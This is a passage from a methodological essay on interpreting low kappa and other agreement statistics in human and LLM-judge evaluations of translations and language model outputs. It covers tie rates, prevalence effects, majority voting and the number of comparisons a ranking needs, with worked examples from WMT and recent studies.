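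If the first and second outputs win equally often across the whole set, P(E) is 1/2. When every comparison has the same p, the formula for kappa becomes

κ = (p² + (1 − p)² − 1/2) / (1/2) = (2p − 1)²

If p varies between comparisons, kappa is the average of (2p − 1)² across them. When one output really is better, p is also the chance that a rater picks it.

| Chance of picking the better output | Agreement between two raters | Kappa |
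|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 77% | 65% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Two raters who are usually right can still have a low kappa, like Uebersax's two diagnosticians. If each rater is right 77% of the time, kappa is only about 0.3, because they mostly make mistakes on different comparisons, and each of those mistakes causes a disagreement. Both would have to be right about 95% of the time to reach 0.8.

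The same pattern holds when raters can call ties. If 20% of verdicts are ties, a kappa of 0.3 could mean that on every comparison 71% of raters prefer one output, 20% call a tie and 9% prefer the other.

Researchers can rarely measure p, because nobody knows for certain which output is better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created the quality differences themselves by telling Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers for 30 legal tasks. When 51 practising lawyers chose between pairs of these answers, they picked the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. If every pair had been equally hard, the kappa between lawyers would have been (2 × 0.669 − 1)² = 0.11. The real value is probably higher, because some pairs are clearer than others and squaring gives the clear ones more weight.

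### Two situations with the same kappa

Since kappa is an average, very different sets of comparisons can produce 0.3. Raters might split 77 to 23 on every comparison, or they might all agree on 30% of comparisons and split 50 to 50 on the rest. Agreement in the second case is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, the same as in the first.

Asking more raters will identify the preferred output in the first case, where every comparison has one, but it won't settle the 70% of comparisons in the second case that have none.

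Two raters per comparison can't show which case applies. Nor can three, because all three agree equally often in both cases. The difference appears with four raters and is obvious with ten:

| | Every comparison splits 77–23 | 30% unanimous, 70% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 65% | 65% |
| All three raters agree | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| All four raters agree | 36% | 39% |
| Four raters split 2–2 | 18% | 26% |
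| All ten raters agree | 8% | 30% |

Six people judged 63 English-to-Czech sentences for the 2011 critique by Bojar and colleagues, which allows a rough test of how disagreement was spread across sentences. Fleiss's kappa was 0.394, which corresponds to a P(A) of about 0.57 with four labels. If every sentence had split the raters in the same proportions, all six would have agreed on 11% to 17% of sentences. If each sentence had been either obvious or pure guesswork, they would have agreed on about 39%. They agreed on 24%, so it seems that some sentences were clear and many others leaned one way. The sample is too small for a more precise conclusion.

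Raters can use ties to mark the comparisons they find close. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 over all verdicts and an average kappa of 0.68 on comparisons where both raters picked a winner, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about close comparisons.

A 77–23 split can have two causes. Raters may have firm preferences, with 77% preferring one output and 23% the other, in which case each rater would give the same verdict if asked again. Or every rater may be unsure, with a 77% chance of choosing the more popular output each time, in which case raters would repeat their own verdicts only 65% of the time. Adding more raters can't separate these explanations, but showing the same raters the same comparison twice can.

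### Systems of similar quality

As two outputs get closer in quality, p approaches 50% and the comparison adds less to kappa. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, explains that kappa behaves like a measure of reliability, meaning how well the ratings distinguish one item from another, so the same amount of rater error gives a lower kappa when the items are alike.

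This may help explain why kappa for Czech to English fell from 0.458 to 0.244 between 2015 and 2016. The similar systems that Bojar and colleagues mentioned came from a tuning task, in which teams adjusted the settings of a shared translation system. Six of the 12 Czech-to-English systems came from that task. The official results put all six in a group of seven that counted as tied, with scores from 0.00 to 0.11, while scores for all 12 systems ranged from −1.48 to 0.62.

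Similarity between systems probably explains only part of the drop for Czech to English. The twelve systems form 66 pairs, 21 of them within the tied group. Even if raters had agreed no better than chance on those 21 pairs and as well as in 2015 on the rest, kappa would have fallen only to about 0.31. Tuning systems had also competed in the Czech tasks in 2015, when kappa was high. For English to Czech, seven tuning systems were tied in a field of 20, which makes 21 tied pairs out of 190. The same calculation predicts a fall from 0.438 to 0.39, close to the published 0.381.

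Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, deliberately paired systems from the 2023 WMT campaign that an automatic metric had rated as similar in quality. Three professional translators compared each pair of passages, and alpha was 0.24 for both Chinese to English and English to German.

The study also weakly supports the idea that raters agree least when the outputs are closest in quality. For the two top-rated systems, alpha was 0.21 for Chinese and 0.16 for German. On the pairs whose wording differed most, where the translators found significant differences in quality despite the metric's rating, it was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.26 for German. The increase may be small partly because alpha, like other pooled coefficients, counts a shared preference for one system as chance agreement.

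Two systems can also be equal on average without being close on individual sentences. The two Czech systems in the 2011 critique won 125 and 118 of the 378 verdicts. One got the grammar mostly right but often chose the wrong words, and the other worked in a very different way. Raters comparing them reached a kappa of 0.394, well above those in the study by Song and colleagues, perhaps because they could see real differences in each sentence.

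Evaluators often want close comparisons, because there is little point in asking experts to confirm an obvious difference. Yang and colleagues tested several ways of creating better and worse legal answers. With some, a language model acting as judge identified the better answer up to 90% of the time. To avoid trivial comparisons, they chose a method where it did so only 67% to 69% of the time. If lawyers had been as accurate as the model, this choice alone would have lowered their kappa from 0.64 to between 0.12 and 0.14.

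### Long sentences

In the 2010 translation data, agreement fell sharply as sentences got longer. Bojar and colleagues plotted kappa against sentence length for all language pairs and found that, without the reference translations, it was at least 0.4, which they considered reasonably high, only for sentences of up to ten words. The median sentence had 20 words. They used a P(E) of 1/3, so kappas based on the actual tie rate would be even lower.

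Short sentences usually give the rater one difference to judge. In a long passage, each translation may have several errors in different places, and the rater has to decide whether a mistranslated name is worse than a clumsy ending. Two careful raters can notice the same errors and weigh them differently. The WMT raters also had to keep five versions in mind, or about 100 words of very similar text for a 20-word sentence.

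Song and colleagues found a similar but less regular pattern when they divided their passages into three groups by length. These are the alphas for translators who chose the better translation without marking errors, with the average number of English words in brackets:

| | Shortest third | Middle third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.30 (13) | 0.18 (28) | 0.21 (53) |
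| English to German | 0.31 (11) | 0.23 (73) | 0.16 (129) |

The shortest passages had the highest agreement in both languages, but the longest Chinese passages had slightly higher agreement than the medium-length ones. Each group had only 34 to 74 passages, so small differences mean little. The drop in agreement from short to medium passages is more reliable because it appears in both studies.

Bojar and colleagues suggested showing fewer translations at a time or splitting long sentences at clause boundaries. But showing fewer translations yields fewer comparisons per screen, and splitting sentences can hide errors that depend on the rest of the sentence.

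### No agreed meaning of "better"

WMT's ranking instructions didn't specify whether a fluent translation with a factual error was better than an awkward but accurate one. In 2016 the organisers took the instructions off the screen to save space and sent them to raters separately.

In one example from the 2011 critique, the English source said that a company called FCC had awarded a tunnel in Slovenia, while the Czech reference translation said that FCC had been awarded it. Both systems followed the English. Without instructions on which text took priority, three raters marked both translations as fine because they matched the source, and three marked both as wrong because they contradicted the reference.

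Raters also differed in strictness. The two systems' main authors disagreed on 28 of the 63 sentences, and on 15 of these, one author rejected both translations while the other chose a winner. Raters also favored different systems. One of the six preferred the first system 32 times and the second 20 times, while another preferred the first 11 times and the second 18 times.

More detailed instructions don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, Lommel, Popović and Burchardt asked professional translators to mark errors in 150 sentences for each translation direction. The translators were given written guidelines, a list of error types and a training webinar, but kappa between pairs of translators still ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 and averaged 0.30.

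Those kappas measure word-by-word agreement on error marks, so they aren't comparable with kappas for rankings, but the disagreements are still informative. In one Spanish translation, two raters agreed that the words in a phrase were in the wrong order but marked different parts of it, apparently because they had different corrections in mind. Lommel and colleagues concluded that some disagreement is inherent in judging translations, since a text has many acceptable translations and quality depends on what the translation is for.

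Marking errors may still help when the rater can see both translations. Song and colleagues compared three methods, each with the same three translators for a given passage:

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choose the better of two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

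Marking errors side by side made a large difference to rater agreement for German and almost none for Chinese. The researchers suggest that it makes raters clarify their reasons, whereas raters who only choose have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. Marking errors took about three times as long as choosing alone. With only two language pairs, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

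Criteria may be even harder to agree on outside translation. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three people compared responses to the same conversations. The kappas between pairs of raters were 0.21, 0.23 and −0.02, although the same raters reached 0.38 to 0.51 on a separate binary label. *AttuneBench* interprets the low values as genuine disagreement about preference, and notes that the lowest was between the two raters who differed most in background, a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis. Three people are too few to link agreement to background. Without repeated judgments from each rater, we also can't tell whether the raters had firm but different tastes or were unsure.

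### Who the raters are

Expert raters sometimes agree more than others, but the evidence for this is weaker than the usual advice to hire professionals suggests. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) re-examined claims that machines had matched or beaten human translators at WMT 2019. Professional translators, and native speakers of the target language with advanced knowledge of the source language, compared human and machine translations of about 300 sentences in each direction. Toral calculated kappa as WMT did in 2016.

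| Direction | Translators | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.326 (2 people) | 0.266 (3 people) |
| English to Russian | 0.239 (4 people) | 0.238 (2 people) |
| German to English | 0.320 (2 people) | One person only |

For English to German, the gap is 0.06. The simple standard error of the translators' kappa is about 0.04, so the gap could easily be due to chance. For English to Russian, there is no gap.

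The effect of expertise is clearer in German to English, where the kappas between the one non-translator and each of the two translators were only 0.107 and 0.125. The non-translator preferred the machine translation to one of the human versions by 66% to 19%, while both translators preferred the human version. This is one person's taste, but it fits Toral's wider finding that non-translators judged machine translations more leniently. Mixing groups with different standards can therefore lower kappa, as seems to have happened at WMT in 2013.

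The same problem can arise in comparisons of language models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used 10,461 comparisons of six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual comparisons. Some of this disagreement would occur between any two pairs of judges, because a verdict from only two people is unreliable.

In *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, Vela and van Genabith (2015) had translation students repeat the 2013 English-to-German ranking task. Kappa was 0.494 in a pilot with 26 raters and 0.510 in the main study with 37, compared with 0.457 for the WMT researchers. Vela and van Genabith considered the difference small and concluded that ranking translations didn't need specialist knowledge.

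The students' kappas are probably too high. The paper lists the chance agreement behind 17 students' self-consistency scores, and ten of the values are below 1/3, with one as low as 0.095. The tie-rate formula shows that chance agreement can't be below 1/3 with three verdicts. Raising those ten values to 1/3 lowers the average self-consistency from 0.745 to 0.70, and the true chance agreement could be higher. The paper doesn't list the chance agreement behind the kappas between students, so nobody can correct those kappas from the published figures. The study therefore can't show that students agreed with each other more than researchers did.

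Although the students had training in translation, most complained that translations of roughly similar quality were very difficult to rank. The order of the systems also changed most in the middle of the table, where the systems were closest.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

If all raters applied the same standard and were equally consistent, they would agree with each other as often as with their own earlier verdicts. Differences in taste can only lower agreement between raters, so average agreement between raters can't exceed average self-consistency.

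This makes it possible to divide the missing agreement into two parts. From 2012 to 2016, WMT's kappas averaged 0.34 between raters and 0.51 for self-consistency. The distance from 0.51 to 1 comes from verdicts that raters wouldn't reliably repeat, and the distance from 0.34 to 0.51 comes from stable differences between people:

| | Share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Agreement beyond chance that raters share | 0.34 |
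| Stable differences between raters | 0.17 |
| Raters' own inconsistency | 0.49 |

On these figures, about three quarters of the missing agreement comes from raters who disagree with themselves. This share is approximate, because WMT didn't measure the two kappas on the same comparisons. The true share could be larger, because raters may have remembered some of the repeated screens, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

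A longer delay between judgments reduces the effect of memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want AI systems to use remembered information, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. With two options and no ties, that would be a kappa of 0.36. Participants repeated their preference 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but we would expect it if people are least consistent about close comparisons.

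A rater who sees no real difference between two outputs but has to choose one may reasonably choose the other next time, so inconsistency isn't always due to carelessness.

### What a better protocol can change

Organisers can remove some of these causes by telling raters whether the source or the reference takes priority and when to call a tie. They can also show two outputs at a time, keep the highlighted passage short while leaving the rest of the document visible, and avoid mixing raters who apply different standards. Repeating some comparisons shows how much inconsistency remains.

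These improvements may not raise kappa much. Song and colleagues had professional translators compare two translations at a time, with passages shown in context, but alpha was only 0.24 when the translators simply chose the better one. That is lower than WMT's average in the ranking years, when raters compared five translations of isolated sentences. The most likely reason is that the systems were closer in quality, which no protocol can change.

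Organisers could raise kappa by adding a very bad system, just as WMT's hidden references once raised it, but the raters would be no better at judging the other systems. Discarding close comparisons has a similar effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" verdicts to test models, because the others were too inconsistent. That makes sense for a test that needs dependable labels, but not for an evaluation of two nearly equal systems, where most comparisons are close.

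How to handle differences in taste depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If a company translates safety manuals, it can tell raters to put accuracy above style, and kappa will probably rise because they are answering a narrower question. If it wants to know which of two chatbots the public prefers, the same instruction would hide the disagreement the company is trying to measure.

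## How to read a low kappa

Readers often look up a kappa of 0.3 on a scale that gives each range of kappa a verbal label. The label for 0.3 differs between scales, and nobody designed them for comparing AI outputs.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch published the best-known scale for interpreting kappa in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). On this scale, agreement is poor when kappa is below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

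Landis and Koch called the divisions of their kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing a single example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients, which gives Cohen's kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. The scale labels both values "fair", although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each group.

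Banerjee and colleagues observed in 1999 that the bands had become standards anyway. They used a different scale, on which values above about 0.75 mean excellent agreement and values below about 0.40 mean poor agreement.

Computational linguists mostly adopted a stricter convention from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Under this convention, values below 0.67 are discounted, values between 0.67 and 0.8 support tentative conclusions, and values of 0.8 or more support firm ones. Di Eugenio and Glass complained that the field had adopted this scale without question, although Krippendorff presented it only as a plausible standard that had emerged from his and his colleagues' work. According to Artstein and Poesio, by 2004 Krippendorff considered even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

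A kappa of 0.3 is therefore "fair", "poor" or too low to support any conclusion, depending on which scale the reader picks.

### Why one scale can't serve every task

Changing only the number of categories can move a kappa from one band to another. Merging the neurologists' four classes into two (certain or probable, and possible or doubtful) raises the Winnipeg kappa from 0.21 to 0.41 and the New Orleans kappa from 0.30 to 0.39. The diagnoses are the same, but Winnipeg moves from "fair" to "moderate" and now has a higher kappa than New Orleans.

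In pairwise comparisons, the tie rate has a similar effect. Under the tie-rate formula, raters need to agree on 79% of comparisons to reach a kappa of 0.67 if a fifth of their verdicts are ties, and on 83.5% if they never call a tie. WMT's raters typically agreed on about 55%.

The 0.67 cut-off also belongs to a different use of labels. Computational linguists applied it to annotated text collections, where one person typically labels each item and later researchers rely on that label. A comparison of two systems uses the average of hundreds or thousands of verdicts, which can be reliable even when individual verdicts are not. Bland argues more generally that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

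Testing whether kappa is above zero doesn't help much either. Cohen thought it trivial to show that raters agree more often than chance would predict, because researchers usually expect far more agreement than that.

A more useful benchmark is the kappa that other studies have found for the same task. James describes a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with such comparisons, especially for subjective tasks. WMT's yearly averages for ranking translations ran from 0.26 to 0.41, so 0.3 is ordinary for that task, while 0.1 would be a reason to look for a problem. The comparison only works if both studies estimated chance agreement the same way.

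### High agreement with a kappa near zero

When nearly all the labels are the same, raters can agree almost all the time and still have a kappa near zero. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of low kappa despite high agreement. The paper studies AI research agents, language models that use software tools to do scientific work. A language model labelled each step in the agents' records, for example as a hypothesis or a test, and then the links between steps. Three experts checked the labels for 25 records and accepted nearly all of them. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of the labels on average, but kappa was only 0.067.

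These overall figures are simple averages of six results:

| Experts | Labels both checked | Agreement | Kappa | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, 1 and 2 | 542 | 92.1% | −0.014 | 0.841 |
| Steps, 1 and 3 | 416 | 94.5% | 0.197 | 0.889 |
| Steps, 2 and 3 | 415 | 98.8% | −0.006 | 0.976 |
| Links, 1 and 2 | 433 | 86.8% | −0.005 | 0.737 |
| Links, 1 and 3 | 343 | 88.0% | 0.233 | 0.761 |
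| Links, 2 and 3 | 343 | 95.6% | −0.005 | 0.913 |

Experts 2 and 3 disagreed on only five of 415 step labels. The published figures fit just one set of counts, in which one expert rejected two labels, the other rejected three, and they had no rejections in common. Chance agreement is then

P(E) = (413 × 412 + 2 × 3) / 415² ≈ 0.9880

and P(A) is 410/415, which is fractionally lower. If the two experts had rejected one label in common, with the same totals, kappa would have jumped from −0.006 to 0.40. A kappa from such lopsided data depends on a handful of items.

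The last column shows the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993. It is the coefficient S under another name. With two labels it equals 2P(A) − 1, so it contains the same information as the raw percentage of agreement. For 92.6% agreement, it is 0.85. Ríos-García and colleagues used it to conclude that the experts agreed substantially and rarely disagreed.

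They are right that disagreement is rare, but there is also a good case for taking the low kappa seriously. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's uses of that label that the other rater matched. It measures whether the raters can recognise the rare category, and high overall agreement is little evidence that they can. Two experts who ignored the material and each rejected a random 4% of the labels would agree about 92% of the time, with a PABAK of about 0.85.

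The experts' acceptance rates show that the low kappa reflects a real difference between them. Expert 1 rejected 56 of the 433 links, about one in eight, while expert 2 rejected only one, which was not among the 56. On the steps, expert 1 rejected 39 labels and expert 2 rejected four, again with no overlap. Expert 3 rejected only three steps, but expert 1 had rejected all three, which is why the kappa between experts 1 and 3 is 0.197. The team can reasonably say that the experts found most labels acceptable, but it has much less evidence that they agreed on what makes a label wrong. Adding some deliberately wrong labels to the sample would have tested whether they did.

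Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. Three language models judged whether medical answers advised the patient to seek lab tests or a specialist, and nearly always said no. Each pair of models agreed on 96% to 98% of answers, but two pairs had a kappa of 0.000 and the third had 0.375. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models did not agree on which answers deserved a yes. The third pair supports this interpretation, because its kappa was well above zero even though its raw agreement, 96.24%, nearly matched that of another pair.

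In parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa was exactly zero because one of the two annotators gave every item the same label. The study reported percentage agreement and Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa, which is better than replacing kappa altogether. *RupeeBias* (2026) reported only PABAK for a check of Hindi–English translations and called the results "almost perfect" on the Landis–Koch scale. With two labels, 90.5% agreement is enough for that rating, even when both raters use the same label for 95% of items and would agree that often by chance.

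The prevalence effect doesn't explain the low kappas in WMT's rankings, because the tie-rate formula puts chance agreement above 0.5 only when more than two thirds of the verdicts are ties. In 2016, chance agreement was between 0.33 and 0.42 for the translation directions described earlier, and those raters had low kappas because they often disagreed.

### Were the raters careless?

Läubli and colleagues hid scrambled translations among their items, so we can check whether their raters were clicking at random. A rater who did so would fail to pick the intact translation two thirds of the time. The raters failed on only one of 40 scrambled articles and five of 128 scrambled sentences, and each time they called a tie instead of preferring the scrambled text. Yet kappa was 0.32 for fluency on whole documents and 0.13 or 0.14 in the other three conditions.

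If raters clicked at random on some items and paid attention to the rest, six failures in 168 checks would mean random clicking on about 5% of items. Both raters would be paying attention on about 90% of comparisons, so removing the random clicks would raise a kappa of 0.32 only to about 0.36. Random clicking therefore can't explain most of the disagreement.

The check has two weaknesses. First, the 40 articles exclude those judged by the fluency rater whom the team replaced for doing badly on them, so the low failure rate describes only raters who had already passed a screening. Second, recognising a scrambled text is far easier than choosing between two competent translations. When Rater E and another rater both picked a side, their document verdicts matched no more often than coin tosses would. Yet E must have got at least 18 of 21 scrambled items right, because the six failures were spread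 over four raters and no one rater can have had more than three. E was paying attention, but not judging by a standard the other raters shared.

Control items can identify a rater who isn't reading, but finding a rater with an unusual standard requires a table of kappas for each pair of raters. Repeated items can then show whether that rater applies the standard consistently.

High agreement doesn't prove careful work either. Artstein and Poesio warn against measuring agreement between raters who discuss difficult cases, or between long-term collaborators who know what the researchers hope to find. Such raters may agree for reasons that aren't in the written instructions, so others following those instructions couldn't reproduce their agreement.

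### Noisy verdicts and reliable majorities

Raters who pick the better of two outputs 77% of the time have a kappa of about 0.3. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote removes many of them. Three raters reach the right answer when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.87

The kappa between two separate panels of the same size rises as well:

| Raters per panel | Majority picks the better output | Kappa between two panels | Kappa between two panels if 30% of comparisons are obvious and 70% are toss-ups |
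|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 95% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The third column shows why a cut-off of 0.67 means little until researchers say whether it applies to single or majority verdicts. Single verdicts from these raters fall far below it, but majorities of five meet it. James cites a framework called k-rater reliability, which measures the consistency of combined labels rather than individual ones.

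Taking a majority vote doesn't help in the last column, because on a toss-up the majority verdict of seven people is as unpredictable as one person's verdict. An evaluator who finds a kappa of 0.3 can collect five verdicts on a sample of comparisons and check how often they split three to two before paying for five verdicts on every comparison.

Läubli and colleagues combined their raters' verdicts by majority vote. For document fluency, raters preferred the human translation in 50% of individual verdicts, and the majority preferred it for 66% of documents. The machine translation's share rose from 22% to 24%, and ties fell from 29% to 10%. For adequacy, the human translation's share fell from 52% to 50%, but the machine translation's fell further, from 37% to 32%.

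The rise to 66% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The figures for the sentence task show that the team ignored ties and counted each item for whichever translation had more votes. Under the same rule, four raters with these overall preferences would give the human translation a majority on about 65% of documents even if their verdicts were unrelated to the document, because voting amplifies whichever preference is more common. The machine's 24% is more informative, because unrelated verdicts would have given it only about 16%. That suggests the raters shared some sense of which articles the machine had translated well, though the difference is only four documents out of 50.

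Voting also amplifies shared mistakes. Suppose the worse answer in a set of comparisons is usually longer, and raters who like long answers pick the better one only 40% of the time. A majority of five such raters would pick it 32% of the time. Artstein and Poesio report that Reidsma and Carletta found the same contrast in machine learning simulations. Models could learn well from very noisy labels if the disagreements had no learnable pattern, but patterned disagreements caused trouble even when agreement was high.

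When raters disagree because their tastes differ, the minority isn't mistaken. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) criticises the usual practice of fitting a single Bradley–Terry ranking to everyone's votes, which treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. If 60% of users slightly prefer one chatbot and 40% strongly prefer another, the first wins more votes, but the second may benefit users more on average. One vote from each of many users shows which chatbot wins more often, but estimating how strongly people prefer one over the other requires repeated comparisons by the same user on the same kind of task.

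### How many comparisons a ranking needs

Researchers who want to know which of two systems is better can average over inputs as well as raters, so they don't need a reliable verdict on any one input. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for the number of comparisons. If raters prefer one system with probability 1/2 + δ, ignoring ties, then a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about

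n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

independent verdicts. Halving the margin δ quadruples the number.

Combining this with the simple model of rater accuracy shows what a low kappa costs. Suppose system A produces the better output on a share w of inputs, and raters pick the better output with probability p. Then A wins with a margin of

δ = (2p − 1)(w − 1/2)

Perfect raters would have a margin of w − 1/2, so imperfect ones need 1/(2p − 1)² times as many comparisons. In this model kappa is (2p − 1)², which means that the number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1/κ:

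| Share of inputs on which A is better | Comparisons needed with perfect raters | Comparisons needed with raters who are right 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,052 | 3,608 |
| 60% | 263 | 902 |
| 70% | 66 | 225 |
| 80% | 29 | 100 |

An evaluation with raters whose kappa is near 0.3 is about three and a half times as expensive, but still possible. The difference in quality between the systems matters much more than the low kappa.

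Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 votes on Arena, not counting ties. For the median pair, 26 votes would have been enough to tell the two models apart. Among the six pairs with margins of no more than 0.10, the median pair needed 506 votes. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means too few votes, and that evaluators shouldn't take it as proof that two models are equal.

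Lee advises evaluators to first estimate the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one example, a model wins 56% of a 50-vote pilot, which implies a need for about 731 votes. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the pilot can't show which model is ahead. It is safer to calculate the number of votes from the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

All of these numbers depend on the verdicts being independent. For a pair with a true split of 55 to 45, Lee calculates that a correlation of only 0.001 between all the verdicts would make the target unreachable, however many votes the evaluators collected. Lee found almost no correlation between Arena votes on the same prompt, but votes by the same person could still be correlated, which is a bigger worry when a handful of raters supply all the verdicts.

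The number of verdicts needed to separate the systems in a full ranking rises with the square of the number of systems. Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, therefore used simulated judges to advise organisers on how many verdicts to collect. Comparing closely matched systems more often reduces the number needed.

Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) tested this in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They applied the TrueSkill method to WMT's 2013 French-to-English data, in which raters had a kappa of 0.275. TrueSkill ranked the 13 systems in the same order after 1,000 comparisons as after 25,000. It needed about 25,000 comparisons to divide the systems into groups that differed reliably, while WMT had collected 80,000. The order differed slightly from the official ranking, which was produced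 with another method.

The same experiments show that a ranking can be much more reliable than a single verdict. The order of systems was stable, but when Sakaguchi and colleagues used their models to predict individual verdicts in the 2013 data from the names of the two systems, the best models were right just under 50% of the time. Even always guessing the most common verdict for each pair of systems would have been right only 52.5% of the time.

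Studies of other kinds of output also find that rankings become stable before scores become precise. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared speech synthesisers for Indian languages, the ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters and, for five or seven systems, about 1,000 sentences. The intervals around the scores were still too wide to tell neighbouring systems apart with confidence. In simulations for *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), which studied image-editing methods, the two stages of the evaluation needed about 12,000 and 14,000 comparisons. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) resampled human votes on 23 pairs of systems with a clear gap between them. For 15 pairs, 25 votes gave the same winner in at least 95% of samples. Seven pairs needed 50 votes and one needed 100.

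Even a stable ranking is only as good as the standard the raters share. If they all favour long answers, collecting ten times as many votes will produce a more precise ranking of systems by length.

### What a kappa of 0.3 permits

The guide below assumes that the evaluators calculated kappa with the tie-rate formula on comparisons like those they want to draw conclusions about.

| Question | What a kappa of 0.3 permits | What to check next |
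|---|---|---|
| Which output is better for this input? | Very little from one verdict. With ties on a fifth of comparisons, another rater would give the same verdict only about 55% of the time. | Ask at least five raters, and treat a three–two split as undecided. |
| Is this rater doing a bad job? | Nothing, because kappa describes the group or pair. The outputs may be close, or another rater may be the unusual one. | Look at the rater's results on control items, agreement with their own earlier verdicts, and kappa with each of the other raters. |
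| Which system is better overall? | A conclusion in either direction, if there are enough independent comparisons. Expect to need roughly three times as many as perfect raters would. | Put an interval on the win rate by resampling inputs and, where possible, raters. Look for a preference, such as length, that all the raters might share. |

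## Using human agreement as the yardstick for a model judge

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge, a large language model that compares outputs in place of a person. To check the judge, the teams have people judge a sample of the same comparisons. If the judge's kappa with the people is about as high as the people's kappa with one another, the teams accept it as a substitute.

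Human agreement is a sensible standard for a model judge when the task has no answer key. A kappa of 0.3 between a model and a person looks poor on a verbal scale, but the kappa between two people may be no higher. The two kappas must measure the same thing, but several 2026 studies compare the kappa between individual people with the kappa between a model and the people's combined verdict.

### How a majority flatters the model

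In the earlier example, independent raters each pick the better output 77% of the time, with no ties. Any two of them have a kappa of 0.29, and a majority of three is right 87% of the time. A fourth person who is exactly as accurate as the others therefore agrees with that majority on 70% of comparisons, which gives a kappa of 0.39. This kappa is higher only because the fourth person is compared with a majority instead of a single rater.

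If all comparisons are equally hard and κ is the kappa between two individuals, an equally good rater's kappa with a majority of three others is

κ(majority) = (3κ − κ²) / 2

With a very large panel, the majority is almost always right and the figure approaches √κ.

| Kappa between two people | Equally good rater against a majority of three | Equally good rater against a very large panel |
|---|---|---|
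| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The last two columns are upper limits. If some comparisons are obvious and the rest are toss-ups, the fourth rater stays at κ. Most real data probably lie between these extremes.

The same effect makes a weaker model appear to match people. A model that is right only 70% of the time has a kappa of 0.29 with the majority vote of three people who are each right 77% of the time, and those people also have a kappa of 0.29 with one another.

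A consensus reached by discussion has the same problem. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world recognise and respond to risks, two experts scored the responses separately and then settled their disagreements. The human kappa measures agreement between the experts' first scores, while each model's kappa measures agreement between the model's scores and the settled scores. If discussion resolves disagreements as well as a third rater's vote would, the settled scores are as accurate as a majority of three, and the model gets the same advantage.

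Researchers make the opposite error, which favours people, when they score a person against a majority that includes that person's own vote. The score then partly measures the person's agreement with themselves. With three raters who are each right 77% of the time, each matches the majority on 82% of comparisons, while an equally accurate rater outside the group matches it on 70%.

### Leaving one person out

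A fair test compares the model and a person with the same other people:

1. Set aside one rater's verdicts.
2. Measure how often that rater agrees with the remaining raters.
3. Measure how often the model agrees with those same remaining raters.
4. Repeat for every rater and average the results.

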